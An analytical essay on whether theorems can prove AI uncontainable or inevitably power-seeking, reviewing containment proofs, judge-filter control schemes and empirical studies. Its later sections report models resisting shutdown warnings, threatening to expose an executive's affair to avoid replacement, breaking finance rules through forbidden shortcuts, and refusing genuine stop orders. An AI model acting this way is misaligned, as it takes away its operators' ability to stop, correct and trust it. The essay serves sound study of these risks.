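In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose someone claims to have such a program, called Halts. Anyone could then write another program, called Contrary, that works like this:

1. Use Halts to predict whether Contrary will stop.
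2. If the prediction is "yes", loop for ever.
3. If the prediction is "no", stop.

A program can get a copy of its own code, so step 1 is possible. Whatever Halts predicts about Contrary is wrong, so Halts doesn't work for every program.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost any question about what programs do. If a property depends only on a program's output for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, then no procedure can tell for every program whether it has that property. Questions about a program's text, such as whether it is under 100 lines long, are still easy.

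Some programs are predictable despite both theorems. For example, a program that starts with any whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 will always stop, because a whole number can be reduced by 1 only finitely many times before reaching 0. This proof covers infinitely many inputs, and nobody has to run the program. Another program halves a number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps, and mathematicians have struggled for decades to prove that it always stops. A programmer who needs a guarantee can write the countdown and avoid the second program. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the general point that any method for the halting problem fails in infinitely many cases but may still succeed in others.

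### Can anyone certify a superintelligence as harmless?

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's result to a program R that receives a description D of the state of the world and then acts on the world. To contain R, a controller must stop it whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure that predicts, for any R and D, whether R will harm people.

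The proof that no procedure can always predict whether a program will harm people uses a program called HaltHarm. HaltHarm runs another program, T, sealed off from the world, and then harms people if and only if T stops. A procedure that could always predict harm could therefore always predict whether a program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

This shows that no procedure can judge every program. To apply the result to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the machine can run any program, that its input may contain any program, and that its language includes an instruction that harms people. Under these assumptions, no procedure can predict what even a single machine will do on every input.

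The proof needs a machine that can turn the result of an arbitrary computation into harm, and the ability to run any program is not enough for that. A machine that can simulate any program, but whose only effect on the world is to switch on a light, is harmless on every input, and proving this doesn't require predicting any of its simulations. Designers have some choice over whether a machine can turn computations into harm, but that choice is limited because a superintelligence that could only switch on a light would be useless.

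The definition of containment is also very demanding, since it requires a controller that never stops a harmless program. A controller could instead run only those programs that come with a proof of harmlessness it can check. It would reject many harmless programs, but if the checker works and the definition of harm is right, it would never approve a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people must at best accept a small rate of error in deciding whether a machine is harmful, but their theorem allows all of those errors to be false alarms.

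Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that undecidable problems can have solvable cases. One of their examples is the busy beaver problem, which is to find the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before stopping. No single method works for every size, but particular sizes may be solvable. They noted that about 40 programs of size five seemed to run for ever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the size-five case.

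Yampolskiy draws a stronger conclusion from a wider range of results. Alfonseca and colleagues report that he argued in 2012 that nobody should ever let an AI out of confinement. He later introduced the term "unverifiability" for the impossibility of fully verifying proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. *Impossibility Results in AI*, which he wrote with Mario Brcic, lists uncontainability beside classic limits of logic, but says that another item, uninterruptibility, holds "only under limited assumptions".

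Yampolskiy's paper on controllability also contains a much shorter argument. Suppose someone orders a fully controlled AI to disobey. Obeying the order would mean disobeying, and disobeying would mean the AI is not fully controlled, so full control is impossible. The unstated premise is that full control includes carrying out orders that contradict themselves. An AI that carried out every order except the contradictory ones would be a countermodel, and its owner would lose nothing. Even the tic-tac-toe program that Yampolskiy accepts as fully controllable could not carry out an order to disobey.

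He is right that we can't have certainty. A proof may contain a mistake, hardware may fail, and a specification may leave something out. Aircraft have the same problems, and engineers deal with them by making failures rare. Someone who thinks that one failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone may consider even a tiny risk too high. But Rice's theorem can't be used to estimate the risk or to decide how much risk to accept.

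### Machines built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary AI, so they propose that developers instead start with a few components that have proven properties and combine them only in ways that preserve those properties. This yields an infinite family of systems with guarantees.

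Above all, Melo and colleagues want an AI that always halts. A neural network with a fixed number of layers does so, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. But a language model that acts as an agent, repeatedly feeding its outputs back in, may run forever. They would add a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps. People could then, in principle, test every input. In an earlier version of the paper, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), they concede that this is rarely practical, because an input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values. Testing every 100-bit input, the length of about 12 characters of text, would take 40 trillion years at a billion inputs a second.

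Melo and colleagues' more practical suggestion is to add a filter, a program called the judge that checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. It is trivial to prove that everything leaving the system has then passed the judge's check. All the difficulty is in writing the judge, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They also point out that the same method could be used to build a provably misaligned machine. A system that halts can be checked, but it can still be dangerous.

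A judge that examines one output at a time can also miss harm that builds up over many. An agent might make a thousand purchases, each within its limit, and bankrupt its owner. The judge has to examine the whole run, which is one reason to require that the run end.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) replies to Melo and colleagues. He grants that exhaustive search can check a single, fixed, finite system, although it may take impossibly long. But he thinks an AI that rewrites itself could turn into any of countless other systems, and a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no procedure can certify safety across all finite configurations. He also uses Rice's theorem to prove that no procedure can always predict whether a system will stay safe after its next rewrite. He concludes that people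 can certify an AI's lasting safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing.

This conclusion does not follow from the theorem. A program could answer 0 to every question, then rewrite itself to answer 1, then 2, and so on up to 9, before returning to 0. If "safe" means always answering with a single digit, anyone can see that this program will always be safe, even though its behaviour never stops changing. This is true even if the same rewriting rule would make some other safe program unsafe, as the theorem assumes. Designers can also choose the rewriting rule as well as the program. For example, they could allow only changes that come with a checked proof of safety.

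A more practical objection is that such a system might be too weak. If an AI could change only in ways that someone had proved safe, it might learn too slowly to be worth building. Alfonseca and colleagues observe that formal verification works for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas people want superintelligence for problems like epidemics and climate change. They may well be right, but this is a prediction about engineering, and the theorems don't support it. Today's AI is better evidence, because developers get large neural networks from training, which does not select for networks that are easy to check. Such a network will obviously finish computing its next output, but it is very hard to prove anything useful about what that output will be.

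Even if every AI were simple enough to check, a proof that one is harmless would depend on a description of the world. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues treats harm as a ready-made instruction in a programming language, but whether a real output does harm depends on the world. The advice "take two tablets" may cure one patient and kill another. A proof that this advice is harmless has to describe the patients, and it is only as reliable as that description. This problem is separate from the halting problem because it affects a three-line program as much as a superintelligence.

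Stated with its full scope, the claim is that no procedure can correctly sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. This is a good reason not to train an AI by whatever method works best and then rely on a perfect checker to vet it. But it doesn't show that people can't build a particular AI that they have good reason to trust.

### The "no free lunch" theorem

Sceptics about superintelligence have also used theorems. In his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that an AI could not rapidly improve itself far beyond human ability. He based one of his premises, that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", on the "no free lunch" theorem. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a well-known version in 1997, showing that every problem-solving method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so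 none does better than chance.

In a small example, someone sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and has to guess the third. One method is to guess that the second digit will repeat, which is right for 000, 100, 011 and 111. The opposite method is right for the other four sequences. If all eight sequences count equally, both methods are right half the time, and so is any other.

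But suppose that 000 and 111 together turn up 90% of the time and the other six sequences share the remaining 10% equally. Guessing a repeat is now right 93% of the time, and the opposite method 7%. The theorem still holds, because it concerns an average that gives every sequence the same weight, but that average doesn't describe a world with patterns. The result depends on the weights, as it does in the theorems about power-seeking.

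In *Quickies*, a blog post from the same year, Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it amounts to saying that nobody can beat brute-force search on random problems. He thought that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, adds that people would do badly in a universe whose future had no simple relation to its past. But in the actual universe, people who learn from experience do better than people who guess.

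Chollet's statement is true if "general" means good at every conceivable problem, but in that sense humans are no more intelligent than snails. An intelligence explosion would require only that machines get much better at the problems that occur in this world, and the theorem doesn't limit that. Chollet had other arguments, for example that most human intelligence lies in culture rather than in individual brains. Aaronson found some of his criticisms valuable but thought nothing in the essay came close to proving an intelligence explosion impossible. He considered Chollet's certainty as unjustified as that of the most confident believers in superintelligence.

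### Is human-like AI too hard to learn?

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that creating AI with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", meaning that the computing time needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a source of data, each consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. Her task is to find a reasonably short program that predicts suitable behaviour noticeably better than chance. The proof connects this task to a puzzle that computer scientists already believed to be intractable. In the puzzle, the solver also receives examples, and has to decide whether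 some short program predicts them perfectly or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. If Dr Ingenia had a fast method that worked on any source of data, she could use it to solve the puzzle.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the words "any source of data". The informal argument concerns data from human behaviour, but the proof allows any source that a computer can sample efficiently, including one that scrambles its answers with a cryptographic code. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour is a single source with a lot of structure. For example, a person's chess moves nearly always follow the rules.

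Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for image recognition. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could use the same steps to "prove" that no computer can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks learned to do in 2012. One could also "prove" it intractable to learn whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

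Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions were meant to strengthen the result, since a task that is intractable under ideal conditions should be at least as hard in real life. Guerzhoy replies that the proof makes her task easier in some ways but harder in another, because she must cope with every possible source.

Defenders might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour includes the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is small. People use pen and paper for long calculations, and data that included their written steps might be much easier to learn from. A repaired proof would also need to define "human-like" exactly and allow for the built-in assumptions of particular learning methods, such as those that make some neural networks good with images.

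Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that learning human-like behaviour is tractable. Even if the proof were repaired, it wouldn't rule out an AI that was far more capable than people and not at all like them.

### When a premise falls

When computer scientists cannot prove that a problem is hard, they often prove that it is hard if some other problem is. Two of the most widely used assumptions of this kind concerned 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and all-pairs shortest paths, the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps respectively. After decades of only slight improvements, researchers hypothesized that no method could lower either exponent.

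In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered. Later that month, *Thin matrix products up to D ≤ N^0.172 and lossless reductions* (Majdoddin, 2026) lowered the exponents further. The last two columns of the table give the share of steps saved when n is a billion, comparing only the powers of n.

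| Problem | Old exponent | Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Majdoddin | Saving, Alman and Vassilevska Williams | Saving, Majdoddin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 2 | 1.9992 | 1.9945 | 1.6% | 11% |
| All-pairs shortest paths | 3 | 2.9995 | 2.9945 | 1.0% | 11% |

With an exponent of 1.9992, n would need about 376 digits before the number of steps fell by half. Even these figures overstate the new method's advantage, because they ignore the fixed factor that multiplies the number of steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams call that factor "enormous" and the algorithms potentially impractical in their current form, so the older program is still the better choice for solving 3SUM today.

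The effect on theory was much larger. For instance, researchers had shown that a substantially faster way to check whether any three of n points lie on one line would refute the 3SUM hypothesis, and they took this as evidence that no such method exists. The new algorithm removes that evidence, but it doesn't provide a faster way to check the points, because the link between the problems runs in only one direction. Nobody knows whether a faster way exists.

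Some older proofs about 3SUM were unconditional and remain valid. One shows that any method limited to testing combinations of three of the numbers at a time needs about n² tests. That proof doesn't apply to the new algorithm, which isn't limited to such tests, much as the Coleman-Mandula theorem doesn't apply to supersymmetry. The algorithm replaces the numbers with a problem about triangles in a network and solves that by multiplying matrices.

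Alman and Vassilevska Williams also listed related hypotheses that their method did not affect. One was about k-SUM, the same problem with k numbers instead of three. They suggested why k-SUM had resisted progress for k of four or more. Six weeks later, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication), k-SUM Hypothesis Refuted for Odd k*, refuted the k-SUM hypothesis for every odd k with a different and simpler approach.

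The proof about Dr Ingenia is also conditional, because it assumes without proof that certain problems have no fast solution. If someone refuted that assumption with an algorithm as slow as the new one for 3SUM, the proof would no longer hold, but learning would be no easier in practice. People have also trained networks on ImageNet even though no one has refuted the assumption.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another can't solve the problem of verification, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor. But Claude wrote its main 3SUM results in a form that Lean, a program for checking proofs, could verify. Lean is far simpler than Claude and could never have found the algorithm, yet it could check every step of the proofs. This worked because "correct" and "at most this many steps" have exact definitions.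 A simple checker could verify an AI's safety in the same way only if someone defined harm as exactly.

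## What tests of existing models show, and what risk arguments still need

Researchers can give existing models a chance to resist shutdown or take more power than a task requires, and count how often they do. Nobody can run these tests on a superintelligence, and the results mainly help forecast the behavior of systems trained in similar ways.

Tests could produce a counterexample to the claim that every capable AI resists shutdown, but it would be hard to establish. If a model accepts shutdown in all 100 trials, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as about 3%, and it might behave differently in another setting.

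### Models that ignored a shutdown warning

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad examines what he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer more problems anyway. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

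Changing the instructions made a large difference. When the user told the models to allow the shutdown, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task still left resistance at 67%, but telling it to put shutdown above "literally any other instruction" reduced resistance to 2%.

In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind looked for the cause by reading the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out in the same setting. They found that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task, and that it often treated the warning as part of a puzzle to solve. Once the instructions said clearly that shutdown took priority, Gemini, o3 and a smaller OpenAI model all stopped resisting. According to Thorstad, resistance also disappeared when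 the models learned that the shutdown was to wipe them and install a more capable system. That is hard to explain if they had been trying to survive.

A commenter on the DeepMind post objected that unclear instructions didn't explain the behavior. According to the commenter, the model had reasoned that shutdown would stop it from completing its task, as instrumental convergence predicts, and merely gave explicit instructions higher priority. The commenter added that nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the researchers replied that a model may avoid shutdown because shutdown would interrupt the task it was just given, or because training has made it protect itself whatever the task. He thought the results showed only the first. He added that the worst outcomes become much easier to avoid if developers can set an AI's goals and limits in plain language.

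The commenter is right that the original result fits Bostrom's thesis, which doesn't require an urge to survive. But it also matters that clear requests to stop have worked. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something unpleasant it has found in the street, but drops it when he asks. A model can likewise prefer finishing its task to stopping, and still prefer to stop if someone asks. We don't yet know whether clear requests will keep working on more capable models trained on much longer tasks, and a test with maths problems can't show this.

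Another commenter pointed to an experiment by Anthropic in which models read fictional company emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Most still did so when they had no assigned goal and the emails said that the replacement would pursue the same aims. Anthropic suspected a mixture of self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the story. This is better evidence of something like self-preservation than the maths test, but the scenario was contrived.

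Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but he doubts that this supports the claim that they will resist when their actions would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In Schlatter's test, no harm followed if a model resisted shutdown, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions were made explicit came from one model. These are good reasons not to extend the result to catastrophes, but they don't show that a model would comply in one, because a low-stakes test is weak evidence either way.

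### Forbidden shortcuts in ordinary work

More recent studies put models in realistic jobs and avoid dramatic stories. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven office and computing tasks. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that would help to finish it but usually broke the rules. In one, the model had to keep a service running despite a budget shortfall, and the shortcut broke a finance rule. Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

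The versions differed in one feature at a time, so they give some idea of the cause. Six of them are the most informative:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| The same, but success is described as critical | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
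| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |

The models rarely took a shortcut that didn't help, so usefulness matters, as the informal argument for instrumental convergence implies. But even with the official procedure blocked, they broke the rule in fewer than one run in five. About a fifth of all 86 cases come from versions in which the shortcut was allowed, so the headline figure includes some cases that weren't disobedience.

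Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. In a small follow-up where procedures were blocked, these two models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When GPT-5.5 couldn't cover the budget shortfall within the rules, it reported the remaining gap and left the task unfinished. This behavior is a counterexample to the claim that any capable agent will use whatever means help with its task, although zero cases in 168 runs can't rule out a true rate of up to about 1.8%.

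*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models as administrators of a simulated computer system, on 2,800 tasks in total. An AI judge looked for actions that gained power or avoided oversight beyond what the task required. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them, or 1.4% of the total. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often seemed confused about which task it was supposed to do. People checked only a sample of the tasks that the judge considered harmless.

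In some runs the researchers warned the models that they would be terminated if they passed too few tasks. If the models had a strong drive to survive, this threat should have raised the share of tasks that the judge flagged. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks with no warning and 7 of 700 with the threat alone. When the researchers said they would check for cheating, it flagged 15 of 700 whether or not they also made the threat. Difficulty seemed to matter more. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 steps, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. The threat did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which often went back to repair earlier failures and openly gave the pass mark as its reason.

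The low rates exclude the models' refusals of a stop order that Azarm and colleagues sent partway through the work. The order contained a code that the models' original instructions had mentioned. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of these orders as attempts to trick it, and GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, asking for better proof that the order was real. The researchers scored the refusals separately as resistance to changing goals, although their own definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. The refusals may reflect sensible suspicion, since an AI administrator that stopped for anyone who knew a code would be easy to sabotage. But the order was genuine, and an operator in an emergency would care little about why the model refused. The same Claude model had taken no shortcuts in the study by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, so a good record on one kind of test doesn't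 show that a model is obedient in general.

### The effects of training and wording

Two other studies used a set of 76 written scenarios about behaviour such as evading shutdown, copying oneself and deceiving people. Another AI judged whether each answer supported such behaviour. The models only wrote answers, so the rates aren't comparable with those from the simulated jobs.

In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 snapshots of a small version of OLMo 3, an open model, from successive stages of training. The rate was 25% after the model had learned to imitate example answers and 38% after it had learned which answers people prefer. During reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the rate reached 46% and then fell to 12%. A larger version started at 36% and also ended lower, at 22%.

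This is evidence against the prediction that more reinforcement learning always produces more power-seeking. The fall is better supported than the peak, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of answers from the final model but only 55% at the peak. The result also covers only one family of models, trained mostly to solve self-contained problems. Other training might have the opposite effect, as it did when later snapshots of o3 sided more with their grader.

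Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, changed only the wording of each scenario, adding a short instruction at the end that told the model either to protect its ability to finish the job or to be open and accept being overruled. For one version of Alibaba's Qwen3, the rate was 82% with the first instruction and 3% with the second. He also reports that larger models had lower rates than smaller ones under the second instruction. But for this version of Qwen3 the difference is about one answer, and he warns against reading much into gaps of a few points.

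One added instruction changes the rate so much that it can't be a fixed property of the model, let alone of every intelligent agent. This steerability helps developers who want obedient models, but Hoscilowicz points out that it also helps anyone who wants a harmful one. Claude's rejection of the stop orders shows the other side of this problem, because a model that resists impostors may also resist its rightful operators.

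### Carlsmith's six steps

An argument that AI is dangerous doesn't need to cover every possible AI. The best-known argument of this narrower kind is in Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report he first circulated in 2021. The argument consists of six claims about what will happen by 2070, and he gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
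|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents that can plan | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe ones seek power over people in high-impact ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

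Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable". *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, says he raised it to more than 10% a year later.

The fourth step says "some", so a well-behaved AI is no counterexample to it. Suppose a reader once thought that step nearly certain, at 95%, because every capable agent must seek power. With Carlsmith's other numbers, the chance of catastrophe is

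0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 7.5%

If the reader then gives up the universal claim and lowers the probability of the step to 40%, the result is 3.2%, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it.

The reader may have to lower more than one number. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad notes that the third step also relies on instrumental convergence, because people defend it by saying that most useful goals give an AI some reason to want power. If the reader also halves that step to 20%, the result is 1.6%.

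The test results can't simply replace the estimate for the fourth step. A model that breaks a finance rule in 5% of runs hasn't sought power over people on a large scale, so the relevant rate could be far lower. But one dangerous system might be enough. If each of 100 independently built systems had a 1% chance of seeking such power, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would. Real systems often share designs and training methods, so their failures may not be independent.

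Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can also bias the result. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, while six at 80% give 26%, so estimating each step slightly too low roughly halves the result. Carlsmith acknowledged the problem in the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, but replied that treating the claim as a single step can hide how many things have to go wrong. He added an appendix with fewer premises. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the reviewer objected that the steps describe how people might fail to avoid a catastrophe, and thought it better to start from what it would take to reach lasting safety, which may also require many things to go right. Both descriptions are legitimate, so an estimate that changes a lot between them isn't very reliable.

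### When a proof of danger fails

Finding that an argument like Omohundro's needs more premises than it states does not show that AI is safe. If an engineer's proof that a bridge will collapse contains a mistake, the bridge may still collapse, and someone has to inspect it. How far a person should lower their estimate of the risk depends on how much of it rested on the proof. The reader above lowered theirs by more than half, while someone who worried mainly because they had watched models ignore stop orders would barely change theirs.

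The opposite mistake is to keep using the failed proof because so much is at stake. High stakes are a reason to look harder for evidence, but they don't make a conclusion more likely to be true. Thorstad says a claim as strong as catastrophic power-seeking needs a "correspondingly strong argument". He applies the same standard to policies based on that claim, and mentions the international summit Britain called in 2023 and a California bill aimed largely at existential risks.

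Defenders of precaution can reply that they need to show only that the chance of a catastrophe isn't negligible, not that a catastrophe is likely. People insure their houses without expecting a fire. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit, a catastrophe would cost 1,000, and the measure would halve the chance of one. The measure is worth taking if the chance without it is above 0.2%, so it is worth taking at either 7.5% or 3.2%. A critic who has refuted only the universal claim may therefore not have weakened the case for the measure.

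This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof before taking any precaution. But it still needs a reason to put the chance above 0.2% rather than at 0.01%. That reason can come from tests of models, knowledge of how training works, or estimates like Carlsmith's, but not from a failed proof. The reply also becomes useless if the imagined loss is so large that any chance of it is enough to justify acting, because the same reasoning would then justify opposite policies. For example, someone could imagine that delaying AI will leave humanity without the medicine it needs in a future plague.

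Precautions also differ in their drawbacks. Clearer shutdown instructions have almost none, while Thorstad argues that some technical proposals for making AIs accept shutdown would make them considerably worse at their work. A weak argument may be enough to justify clearer instructions but not those proposals.

### Why decisive arguments are hard to find

In his notes on superintelligence, Nielsen gives three reasons why nobody should expect a conclusive case, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

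- The most convincing argument for extinction would describe in detail how to cause it, and publishing that description would create the danger.
- A sufficiently convincing warning would lead people to act, which would make the predicted disaster less likely.
- If people can describe a route to disaster in detail, it doesn't require superhuman intelligence, so it may not be the route a superintelligence would take.

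Nielsen thinks these obstacles exist whether or not the danger is real, and affect both sides. A sceptic who shows that one described route would fail hasn't ruled out the routes nobody has described. A peaceful outcome wouldn't prove the sceptic right either, since the warnings might have worked. He also dislikes asking for a single "probability of doom", because the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

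The paradoxes explain why some arguments are vague, but they don't make those arguments any stronger. People can still study many questions openly, such as how often a model ignores a stop order, because publishing the results doesn't help anyone destroy the world.

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, attributes much of the disagreement about the risk to how much evidence people need to be convinced. Some want direct proof, while others, including him, find simple models and plausible scenarios worrying enough. He compares this with the early debate about climate change, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström used different simple models and reached opposite conclusions. Satisfactory climate models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s. He thinks the study of superintelligence is still at the stage of simple models, and that moving beyond it may be harder because a superintelligence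 could do things nobody can predict.

### Danger without loss of control

Nielsen thinks the basic problem is the power that a superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, which would be dangerous even if AI never escaped control. Deep understanding of nature tends to bring both useful and dangerous abilities. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped produce modern electronics and nuclear weapons. A superintelligence might discover what he calls a recipe for ruin, a cheap and simple way to kill most or all of humanity. Nobody knows whether one exists, but he suggests that one might, because fire would come close if the atmosphere contained much more oxygen.

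The objections to instrumental convergence don't affect this argument, because it doesn't depend on what AIs want and applies even to a perfectly obedient system. But a recipe has to exist, a superintelligence has to find it, the safeguards that stop the AI from revealing it have to fail, and someone has to use it. Nielsen doubts that people can rely on any of these steps not happening. He is most persuasive about safeguards, since people have already removed them cheaply from models that anyone can download. The existence of a recipe is much less certain. Nielsen thinks the best reply to the argument is that institutions will adapt, with AI's help, as smaller problems appear, but he fears that AI will advance too fast for that.

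If he is right, making AIs obedient won't be enough, and may make matters worse by making powerful systems easier to sell. He would put more effort into strengthening governments, other institutions and defences outside the AI companies.
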